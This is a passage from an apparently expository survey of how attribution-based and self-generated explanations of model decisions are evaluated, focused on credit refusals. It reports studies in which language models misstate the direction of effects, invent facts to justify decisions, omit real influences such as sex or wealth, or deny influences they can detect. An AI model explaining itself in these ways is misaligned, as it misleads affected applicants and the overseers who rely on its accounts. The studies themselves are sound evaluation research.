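SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken when they describe this theorem as a proof that the two cannot coexist. The theorem concerns the worst case, for a user who knows nothing else about the model, so it does not show that attributions are uninformative about every model. Its exact wording does not cover a scorer made of decision trees, because the output changes in steps, but the same construction seems to work with steps.

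The experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the example being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data.

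### Testing an attribution by deleting inputs

Researchers often check an explanation by removing the inputs it names and running the model again. Two common measures, which Shanklin and colleagues set out side by side, are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the output it gave, $R$ is the set of inputs that the explanation names, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the case with those inputs removed, and $x^{R}$ is the case with only those inputs. It is better for comprehensiveness to be high, meaning that the score falls a long way without the named inputs, and for sufficiency to be low, meaning that those inputs alone nearly reproduce the score.

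The two measures can favour different explanations. In Shanklin and colleagues' credit example, the four factors together raise the log-odds by 9.5. Replacing a factor with the reference value counts as deleting it, which gives these results for three possible notices:

| Reasons in the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
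| Short history and delinquency | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Short history and heavy credit use | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Naming the short history and the delinquency scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing them also removes the joint effect of history and credit use. The delinquency and the inquiries score higher on sufficiency, and SHAP would produce a notice naming the same two.

Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight such criteria and found that they differ in which changed cases they use, what counts as a good result, and how they combine the results. They argue that no single criterion is the correct one, because a list of inputs can be interpreted in more than one way. "Short history and delinquency" could mean that she would have scored much better without them, or that they would have been enough by themselves to get her application rejected. An auditor has to choose an interpretation of the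 notice before testing it. This seems right, and it explains why a high faithfulness score means little unless the person reporting it also names the criterion.

Deletion can also mislead because a case with some inputs removed may look unlike anything in the training data. The score may then fall because the case is strange rather than because the inputs mattered. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the model without those inputs, but they are then testing a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

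### SHAP on a language model's internal features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP's attributions with the effects of changing features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They split the model's activations into features and trained a simple classifier to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. SHAP then attributed the classifier's output to the features. They also increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its output toward "wonderful" or "awful".

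Across 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP attribution had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of its measured effect, depending on the classifier, so SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered. It gave no indication of the direction of their effects, where the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16 and could easily be due to chance. SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are correct.

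This evidence against SHAP is limited because SHAP was explaining the classifier, while Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects on GPT-2 itself, which may use the features differently. Averaging the attributions is also a likely reason they failed to predict direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in the reference reviews. Both sets came from the same collection, so that difference should be close to zero, with its sign largely due to chance. The classifier's weights alone did predict direction (0.41). Attributions for single sentences also did better than the averages, although the correlation was only 0.14 among the features active in the sentence.

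### An exact answer to a narrow question

Defenders of SHAP can accept nearly all of this. The 0.30 is exactly the average effect of the applicant's debt ratio over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed, relative to a stated reference person, and no theorem contradicts this. Sarpong and Commey see most known failures as uses of a method for a question it was not designed to answer. They propose a checklist so that researchers report the reference, the treatment of absent inputs and the other choices behind each attribution.

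The defence works for a reader who knows those choices and wants that average. The applicant probably does not, and she may read the number as advice. A bank can describe its reference applicant in a few words, but most people would rather know the effect of changing a feature than an average over the orders in which features could be changed.

That effect is easy to get by running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether a model responds to an input at all. If the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a range $\delta$, and never changes faster than $L$ per unit of input, then $n$ runs at random points in the range detect the change with a probability of at least

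$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of just over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

The applicant's question about her debt ratio needs far fewer runs. The bank already made them when it calculated her attributions, and it can quote the results directly. For a scorer with 18 inputs, the bank can use the attributions to choose which changes to try first, then report the resulting scores.

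## Whether the written answer keeps to the evidence it was given

Even if the bank chooses a sensible reference applicant, calculates the attributions correctly and passes them to the answering model, the applicant sees only what that model writes. The written answer could give a wrong number, list the reasons in the wrong order, or present something as counting against her when it counted in her favour.

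Answering models need the attributions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) reports that when language models ranked the inputs to a credit model by importance on their own, their rankings generally agreed poorly with SHAP's. But a model can also misreport attributions it has been given. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), Pratama and Tseng gave phi-2, a small language model, the four main inputs behind a credit prediction and the direction of each one's effect, and asked it to name at least three and describe how they changed the risk. In one case they audited, phi-2 described three of the four inputs as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it.

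One case from a very small model doesn't show how often this happens. Measuring that takes a check that can run on hundreds of answers.

### Extracting claims and comparing them with the table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed a check with three steps.

1. The answering model receives a table of the most important inputs, with their values and SHAP attributions, and writes an explanation in prose.
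2. A second language model reads the prose without seeing the attributions. For each input, it extracts the value the prose gives, the sign (whether the input pushed the output up or down) and the rank (its place in the order of importance).
3. An ordinary program compares these with the original table.

The language model only has to read, and the program does the comparing. This division makes sense because, according to research that Lukassen and colleagues cite, language models that grade texts are worse at verifying numbers than at judging general quality.

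Value, sign and rank each get a separate accuracy score, calculated in the same way:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)$$

Here $J$ is the set of inputs for which the prose gives the quantity, $|J|$ is its size, $x_j$ is what the second model extracted for input $j$, and $x_j^*$ is the correct entry. The term $\delta(x_j, x_j^*)$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

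For example, suppose the bank adds a third input to its scorer, the time an applicant has spent in her current job. The applicant has been in hers for eight months. Oddly, this lowers her estimated risk slightly, with an attribution of −0.05. The answering model writes:

> We refused your application mainly because your debt ratio is 45%. Your 14-month credit history and short time in your current job also counted against you.

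| Input | Correct entry | Extracted from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 45%, raised the risk, first | 45%, raised the risk, first |
| Credit history | 14 months, raised the risk, second | 14 months, raised the risk, second |
| Time in job | 8 months, lowered the risk, third | no value, raised the risk, third |

Both values in the reply are right, so value accuracy is 100%. Rank accuracy is also 100%, but sign accuracy is only 67%. The applicant has no way to notice the sign error, because lenders often prefer people who have been in a job for longer. She might wait another year before reapplying, although nothing in the table suggests that this would help.

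Small differences in the formula make scores from different papers hard to compare. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) count a missing value as correct instead of leaving it out. If the reply had given the debt ratio as 54%, value accuracy would be 50% by the first formula and 67% by theirs.

The check also depends on the second model reading the explanation correctly. It has the most trouble with rank, because prose is often vague about how important each factor is. He and Martens give the example of an explanation in which one factor "slightly" improved a football team's chances and the next gave them a "minor" boost. Most of the known extraction mistakes are false alarms about explanations that are arguably correct. In validation tests by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, the second model raised some false alarms but missed no errors.

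Asking readers whether an explanation is clear can't replace this check. While developing a tool that adds written explanations to SHAP charts, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (*ContextualSHAP*, 2025) noticed that ChatGPT sometimes confused a model's average output with its output for the person in question. They added definitions to the prompt, then asked users how understandable the explanations were. Users could rate an explanation as understandable even if it still swapped the two numbers.

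### Five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report the most detailed results in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They used four public datasets: loan applications from 1970s Germany, a survey of employees in Saudi Arabia, records of Portuguese secondary-school students, and records of American law students. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and attached an unfavourable decision to its output. For instance, applicants with a high predicted credit risk were refused a loan, and employees predicted to resign were refused promotion.

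They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each dataset, and five language models explained all 400. Each prompt contained the person's details, the averages among people who got the favourable decision, the predicted probability, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP attributions. It also included a note that positive attributions pushed towards the unfavourable outcome and negative ones away from it. The models had up to 250 words to explain the decision to the person and suggest what to do next.

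Grok 4.20 did the extraction. Its developer had made none of the five answering models. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct.

| Answering model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy on German loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
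| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

GPT-4o mini had a sign accuracy of 71.2%. Each explanation covered three inputs, so it got nearly one direction wrong per explanation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about one wrong in every 24 explanations. All five models copied values more accurately than they described directions, although for Claude the difference was tiny. Four of them gave the predicted probability correctly every time, and Ministral 14B failed to do so only in some of the explanations for Saudi employees.

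Even Claude, the best model, sometimes ranked inputs in the wrong order. Its rank accuracy on the German loans was 84%, and since swapping two inputs misplaces both, roughly one explanation in four had such an error. The measure counts all swaps equally, so some of these errors may have involved two inputs of almost equal importance.

Most of the variation seems to come from model size. The two most expensive models did best, while Ministral 14B did badly even though it dates from December 2025 and is more than a year newer than GPT-4o mini. This matters to a bank that wants to keep applicants' details on its own servers, because small models are the easiest to run there. None of the five is among the strongest models now available, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

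Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in explanations of mortgage risk. The language models reliably named the influential factors but were less reliable about the direction of their effects. However, the choice of language model mattered less in their study than the kind of evidence it received. The two studies are compatible because Van den Bulck and colleagues gave every model the same kind of SHAP table, while Zandi and colleagues also used evidence from a network of related loans and had fine-tuned two of their three language models for the task.

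### Why models reverse a direction

In 86% of the sign errors, the model presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision. If the errors were random, they would go in each direction about equally often. The two small models misrepresented more than half of all favourable inputs in this way, and Claude misrepresented 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods, and they identified two causes by reading the explanations.

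First, a model's expectations about the world override the table. Among the Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always pushed the prediction in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 explanations, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The German loans had three similar cases. Having no current account with the bank, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" sounds bad, but the predictor treated each as favourable. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

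He and Martens saw the same thing in a different set of explanations. For one student, the lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the answering model described it as a disadvantage. The answering model may well be right about family support, but the student is asking about the predictor. An unexpected effect can also be the first sign that the predictor is faulty, and an explanation that reverses the effect without saying so hides the fault.

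The second cause is the need to justify a decision. The school could assign remedial classes to students who would probably pass, because its threshold was only a 10% predicted chance of failing. For a third of the students in the sample, all three main inputs pushed towards passing. An accurate explanation would have said that these inputs were in the student's favour but the risk was still above the threshold. Instead, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B described strengths as weaknesses. For some students who had never failed a class, they wrote "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

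GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts. In explanations to employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers", and added that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced the employees' own value with the most common value among those who got the promotion, then made up the point about confidence to fit.

Both causes could affect the answer the loan applicant gets. Her eight months in the job count in her favour but sound like a weakness, and she is asking about a refusal, which could bias the model towards finding faults. A bank could reduce the second problem by telling the answering model explicitly that some inputs may favour the applicant. Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompt already implied this by asking whether each input had pushed towards or away from the decision, and the small models still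 got it wrong.

### Who receives the wrong explanations

The reversal of work experience affected some groups much more than others. Of the women in the Saudi sample, 53% had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. The difference by age was larger, at 69% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 16% of older ones. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important input to 37% of women and 70% of men, and to 34% of younger employees and 67% of older ones.

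To test whether the model was reacting to age itself, Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only the stated age of the younger employees. Accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 32%. So the model was making the same mistake about anyone with that much experience, and more of those people happened to be young or female.

Removing sex and age from the prompt therefore doesn't solve the problem, and in some cases it lowered accuracy. GPT-4o mini gave women 95.6% of values correctly when the prompt included these details and 84.2% when it didn't. Using a more accurate model helps. The study found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups or versions of the prompt, and none of them involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

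But the stronger models treated groups differently in other ways. When the prompt included the race of law school applicants, Claude told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Changing the stated race of the non-white applicants to white reduced their rate to 10%. The disclaimer is true, but it uses up some of the 250 words. Claude told non-white applicants about 14.7% of the less important inputs when it knew their race, compared with 28.0% when it did not. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positive explanations for boys than for girls, and this difference disappeared when the prompt left out their sex.

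Removing the details from the prompt reduces these problems. Without them, the study found no significant differences between groups for the two strongest models, though with only 100 people per dataset it could easily have missed small differences.

### Sending errors back for revision

A program that can detect a wrong direction can also request a correction before anyone reads the explanation. He and Martens tested this on 100 explanations that DeepSeek-V3 had written about student grades, football awards, German loans, diabetes and strokes. Each explanation was supposed to cover four inputs.

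1. A language model extracts the value, sign and rank of each input.
2. A program compares them with the SHAP table and lists the errors, for example that the text has the wrong sign for an input.
3. A language model revises the explanation using this list and the original table.
4. The process starts again, and stops when the program finds no errors or after three rounds of checking.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the extraction and the revision, the number of explanations with at least one error fell from 30 to 6, then to 3. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%, and rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%.

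Some models needed more guidance. With feedback that only identified the wrong entries, 14 of DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations still had errors at the end, compared with 5 when a further component explained how to correct each entry. Claude did better with the vaguer feedback, apparently because this let it reword whole passages. It replaced phrases such as "a minor boost" with "the third most important feature", which was harder to misread.

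He and Martens ran the process for ten rounds, but most models stopped improving after the first two revisions. Nearly all the remaining errors were extraction mistakes. A majority vote among five extracting models reduced these in most cases, and cut Claude's total from 3 to 1. Explanations of eight inputs were harder to correct, and three of the five models ended with a rank accuracy of only 80% to 83%.

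In another version of the system, an additional language model suggested ways to make the text flow better. Rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%, and 28 of the explanations ended up with errors, almost as many as at the start. The stylistic advice was often sensible in itself. One suggestion was to move a negative factor after all the positive ones because it interrupted them, but the original order had shown which factors mattered most. A bank that asks a model to polish its explanations should therefore run the check again.

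The fall from 30 to 3 probably overstates the improvement. The same extraction step guided the revisions and measured the result, so any error it missed would have counted as a success. He and Martens examined the explanations that still seemed wrong but thought it impractical to examine all those that passed. They relied on their earlier finding that missed errors are rare. That finding came from ordinary explanations, not ones a model had rewritten until they passed. The starting batch was also the worst of four, chosen to leave room for improvement.

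### Testing each claim on the explained model

Comparing the text with a SHAP table can't reveal whether the table itself is misleading about the model. Another approach is to treat each sentence of a draft as a prediction and run the explained model to test it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that does this after a language model has chosen its tools and written a draft.

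1. The language model splits the draft into separate claims about the explained model.
2. It notes what supports each claim. SHAP values and the language model's own general knowledge do not count as sufficient support.
3. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests, and writes down beforehand which result would count against the claim.
4. It runs the tests by changing the input and recording what the explained model does.
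5. It labels each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. The final answer keeps the corroborated claims, drops or rewrites the refuted ones, and either omits the inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

They tested it on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The models being explained were three programs that had learned to play the game with different rewards. One was rewarded for finding diamonds, one was rewarded for collecting items, and one lost points for attacking monsters. A draft might claim that a program made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. To test this, the system can remove the iron from the scene and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, that is evidence against the claim.

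To score an explanation, another language model used it to make five predictions about what the program would do in altered scenes, and these were checked against the program's actual choices. Over 41 questions, the full system scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative, a display of raw results from several explanation tools. Without the testing step, the system scored 0.17, but its answers were just as fluent and relevant, so readers would have had little reason to trust them less.

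Kim and colleagues also asked the language model to reflect on the same drafts and decide what to keep, revise or remove, without running any tests. The resulting answers scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts, so the gain did not come from having a second chance to write the answer. In a direct comparison, testing beat reflection on 34 of the 41 questions. This is good evidence that asking a model to check its own work is a poor substitute for running the model being explained.

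Part of the gain may still come from the scoring method. The system tests claims by altering the scene, and the score measures how well an explanation predicts what happens in altered scenes. An answer that reports a few test results will therefore lead to predictions that are easy to get right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that 0.46 is not the share of statements that are true. They also had no comparison system that could run the game program equally often without testing particular claims.

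The results on tabular data, which are closer to the applicant's case, were much weaker. On predictors of diabetes, reoffending and German credit risk, the system scored 0.70 with testing and 0.71 without it, while guessing would score about 0.5. A language model with no tools scored 0.74. General knowledge was enough because these predictors mostly behave as anyone would expect.

Kim and colleagues then removed the most important input from each predictor and retrained it. The score of the model without tools dropped to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while the full system scored 0.71. The full system's advantage over the version without testing was still only 0.04. So there is little evidence yet that testing each claim improves explanations of an ordinary credit scorer. Testing is most likely to help when the scorer does something surprising, which is also when small models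 reverse directions.

In the loan example, we could test the claim that her short time in the job counted against her by replacing it with the reference applicant's time in the job and running the scorer again. If the claim is true, her risk score should fall. Testing takes a modest amount of computation for one answer. Kim and colleagues' system uses about 39,000 tokens per question with testing, compared with about 15,000 without it.

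However, changing one input at a time can wrongly refute a true claim if either of two inputs is enough to raise the risk. The system could change each one alone, find no drop in the score, and remove both claims, leaving the applicant with no reason for the refusal. To find the cause, it would have to change both inputs together, and a language model would have to propose that test.

The two kinds of check can also contradict each other. Suppose an input adds 0.10 to the risk on its own, but its joint effect with another input is −0.15. Its attribution is 0.10 minus half of 0.15, or 0.025, so the reply must say that the input raised the risk to pass the extraction check. But changing the input back to its reference value would increase the risk by 0.05, which seems to refute that statement. A reply can avoid the conflict by saying what would happen if the input changed, rather than that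 it "counted against" her.

### True numbers, invented reasons

An explanation can score 100% on value, sign and rank and still contain many claims that nobody has checked. Van den Bulck and colleagues print an explanation with perfect scores that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a German applicant who wanted to repay a loan over 48 months. It even correctly tells the applicant that the "critical" credit history worked in his or her favour.

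The explanation then advises the applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months as "the most impactful step", and also suggests borrowing less and building up the current account. This may be good advice, but the attributions don't establish it, and the study did not run the predictor with a shorter loan. Testing claims on the model would be most useful for advice like this, since one more run would show whether the shorter loan brings the risk below the threshold.

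The check also misses comparisons with other people. The extracting model was instructed to ignore any averages in the text so that it wouldn't mistake them for the person's own details. For the loan applicant, this means that the sentence that best answers her follow-up question, that debt raised the estimate more for her than for 96% of applicants, goes unchecked. A bank could check this sentence too by extracting the percentage and comparing it with the calculated one. All of these studies scored single answers, so they don't show whether a model keeps to the evidence over several questions in a row.

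The reasons an answer gives to connect correct numbers are the hardest part to check. Suppose the answering model writes that the applicant's debt ratio of 45% counted most because her income is irregular. The value, sign and rank are all correct, but the scorer has no input for how regular her income is. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions "assumptions". They requested them in their prompt because a story with reasons is easier to follow than a list of effects.

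They tried to score assumptions by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the ones before it. Llama 3 8B gave "Exercise is unhealthy" almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", so the measure can pick out some absurd claims. It worked poorly when He and Martens tried it on assumptions taken from full explanations, where they found only negligible differences that they could not interpret.

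Even a perfect measure of this kind would not solve the applicant's problem. Irregular income does make fixed repayments harder, so the assumption would get a low perplexity and a fact-checker would approve it. It is false only as an explanation of her refusal. The bank cannot test it directly by rerunning the scorer, because the scorer has no input for regular income to change. The bank can catch it more simply by rejecting any stated cause that is not one of the scorer's inputs. That rule would not catch a statement that high debt counted because it leaves little room for emergencies, since debt is a real input and nothing in the scorer could confirm or refute the reason.

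## What tests of self-explanations can and cannot show

A program can compare an assistant's explanation of the credit scorer with the scorer's SHAP table. But when a language model itself refuses the applicant and explains why, not even its developers have a table of its true reasons, because the decision depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers therefore test self-explanations indirectly, by working out what should happen if an explanation is faithful and checking whether it does.

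One indirect test compares a model's explanations with word weights from a simpler model. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) trained linear classifiers, which give each word a fixed weight, on the same tasks that DeepSeek-R1 performed, such as judging film reviews. When R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the words that the classifier counted in favour of the answer. When R1 was wrong, they mentioned more of the words that counted against it. But as Patil points out, this measures agreement with outside evidence. R1 may mention "dull" because people who dislike a film often call it dull, whether or not the word affected R1's own answer.

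### Inserting a word that changes the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a test that creates a known influence on the answer.

1. The model answers a question about a text.
2. A program inserts a word or short phrase, often an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb.
3. The model answers again and explains its new answer.
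4. If the answer has changed and the explanation doesn't mention the insertion, the explanation is unfaithful.

In one case, a text described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra. The model had to decide whether the sentence "A tall person in a suit" followed from the text, contradicted it, or did neither. It first answered "neither". When the program changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model answered that the sentence contradicted the text, but its explanation did not mention the color: "A man is not a tall person."

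Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5, a small language model, on three datasets. The worst version on each dataset failed in this way in 37% to 59% of cases. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but much larger models fail in the same way. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen 2.5 72B, in which an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building. The model first gave a 99.8% probability that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it gave a 94% probability that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

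A pass shows only that the explanation contains the inserted word, so a model could pass every time by copying out the whole input, as Siegel and colleagues prove. To account for this, they also count how often explanations mention insertions that made no difference, and calculate the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Cheah and colleagues use this correlation to measure the results of their training.

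The correlation has a weakness of its own. Let $t$ be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of uninfluential ones that they mention, and $k$ the number of influential insertions divided by the number of uninfluential ones. Then

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-f)}{\sqrt{(tk+f)\,\bigl((1-t)k+(1-f)\bigr)}}$$

A model that mentions half of the influential insertions and a tenth of the others scores 0.44 if half of all insertions are influential, but only 0.27 if one in twenty is, even though it has explained itself equally well in both cases. This difference matters in practice because inserting random words rarely changes a model's answer. Siegel and colleagues propose asking for explanations at several levels of detail and measuring how well mentions separate influential insertions from the rest, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance)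 to 1. This score does not depend on how common influential insertions are.

Even with these repairs, an explanation can pass by using the inserted word without indicating that it changed the answer, as Llama's explanation did with "tutorially" after Cheah and colleagues' training. A faithful explanation can also fail if it omits the inserted word, because the insertion may have drawn the model's attention to another part of the text, which then changed the answer. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare.

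In 2026, Cheah and colleagues showed that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to say yes or no when asked if an inserted word had changed its answer. Before training, its replies were uncorrelated with the truth; afterward, the correlation was 0.54. But when asked for ordinary explanations, models trained this way often left out the influence or denied that it had affected them. A failed insertion test therefore doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or just didn't report it.

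### Removing the words that the model called important

If the model's explanation is right that the applicant's debt ratio was essential to its decision, the model should struggle to decide without that ratio. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* The model classifies a film review, then lists the words needed to tell whether the review is positive. A program replaces those words with REDACTED, and the model classifies the result in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer. "Unknown" is a permitted answer. If the review is "The movie was excellent" and the model lists "excellent", it should answer "unknown" to "The movie was REDACTED".

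Madsen and colleagues also ran the editing check that Kalyvas and colleagues later used, in which a model tries to reverse its own answer by editing the input. In their example, Llama 2 70B rejects a job applicant with a biology degree, changes the degree to computer science, and accepts the edited CV in a new conversation, so the explanation passes the check.

Success depended heavily on the model, the task and the form of the explanation. Llama 2 70B's edits worked consistently only on film reviews, and its word lists only on two other tasks. On film reviews, Mistral 7B did best with word lists, and Falcon 40B did best when it blanked out the words itself. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

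A model can pass the removal test by listing too many words. The bank's model could list the debt ratio, credit history, income and loan officer's note, and pass even if only the note had mattered. Madsen and colleagues did not see models redact everything, but nothing in the test prevents it. This problem is more serious when researchers train models to do well on the test, as in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), because training can reward any behaviour that raises the score.

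A failed test is also ambiguous, as it is when researchers test an attribution by deleting inputs. Language models sometimes still classify a review after researchers delete every emotional word, perhaps by guessing from the remaining words. The deleted words may still have determined the original answer.

The newest results for the editing check, from *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), show that success still depends on the task, as it did in 2024. For three Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, 64% to 67% of the edits a model made changed its own answer when the task was to judge how two sentences relate, but only 31% to 38% did when the task was to identify the topic of a news story.

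### Comparing influences on the answer and the explanation

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) proposed CC-SHAP, which uses SHAP to estimate how much each part of the input affected the model's answer and how much it affected the wording of the explanation. If the two patterns differ, the model was probably using different information when it explained itself than when it answered. The measure does not require anyone to plant an influence or read the explanation.

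For each word or part of a word that the model writes, SHAP gives every part of the input a contribution. The method divides these contributions by the sum of their absolute sizes and averages them over the text. If $a_j$ is the average for input $j$ when the model answers, and $e_j$ is the average when it explains, then

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

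The score is 1 if the patterns are identical and −1 if they are exact opposites. Suppose the loan officer's note accounts for 0.7 of the refusal, the applicant's debt ratio for 0.2 and her credit history for 0.1. In the explanation, their shares are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. CC-SHAP is then 0.44, which suggests that the explanation draws on different parts of her file than the refusal did.

A misleading explanation can still score high because the method does not account for what the words mean. The note might influence every sentence of the explanation by leading the model to write a stern account of the applicant's debts that never mentions the note. The influences on the answer and the explanation would match, but the applicant would learn nothing about the real cause of the answer. A faithful explanation could also score low, because writing several grammatical sentences may depend on parts of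 the input that a one-word answer does not need.

In Parcalabescu and Frank's main results, the average CC-SHAP scores for 11 models on three tasks were between −0.21 and 0.35. Models trained to chat usually scored higher than the versions without that training. There is no obvious score at which an explanation becomes faithful enough, so CC-SHAP is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single explanation.

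Wang and colleagues have since used CC-SHAP, along with a hint test and the editing check, on six Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to see how faithfulness changes when a model's parameters are stored less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. On average, faithfulness fell by at most 3.9%, and it fell less in larger models. This is mildly reassuring for a bank that wants to run a compressed model on its own servers, but they found larger drops in some cases and recommend testing each intended use.

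### Changing a whole fact

The applicant cares about facts such as her debt ratio, which an explanation may describe without using any words from her application. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore test concepts instead of words in *Walk the Talk?*. In an example based on earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it picked the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

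The full method has four steps.

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept is different or missing.
2. The model being tested answers each version 50 times, with explanations.
3. The researchers estimate how much each concept affects the answers, and how often the explanations imply that it did.
4. They calculate the correlation between these two quantities over all the concepts.

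For a concept $C$, the effect on the answers is

$$\text{effect}(C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{C \to v})\,\big\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probabilities of the possible answers to the original question, and $x_{C \to v}$ is the question with the concept changed to $v$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are the same. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate, the researchers also use results for similar concepts in other questions.

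On questions designed to expose social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The study used only 30 questions of each kind, and the margins of error overlap too much to establish which model explains itself best.

The method's main advantage is revealing which reasons the explanations leave out. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that the answer was undetermined, explaining that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. The actions were still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to its caution.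 Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the model to avoid such judgements.

A model can score high even when its explanations usually omit a large influence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question because it always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect on its answers. The men's wealth had the next largest effect, about three quarters the size, but only 2% of explanations mentioned it. The method also doesn't check the direction of an effect, so an explanation that describes high debt as helping the applicant would count as correctly citing debt. It also can't detect an influence that GPT-4o left off the list of concepts.

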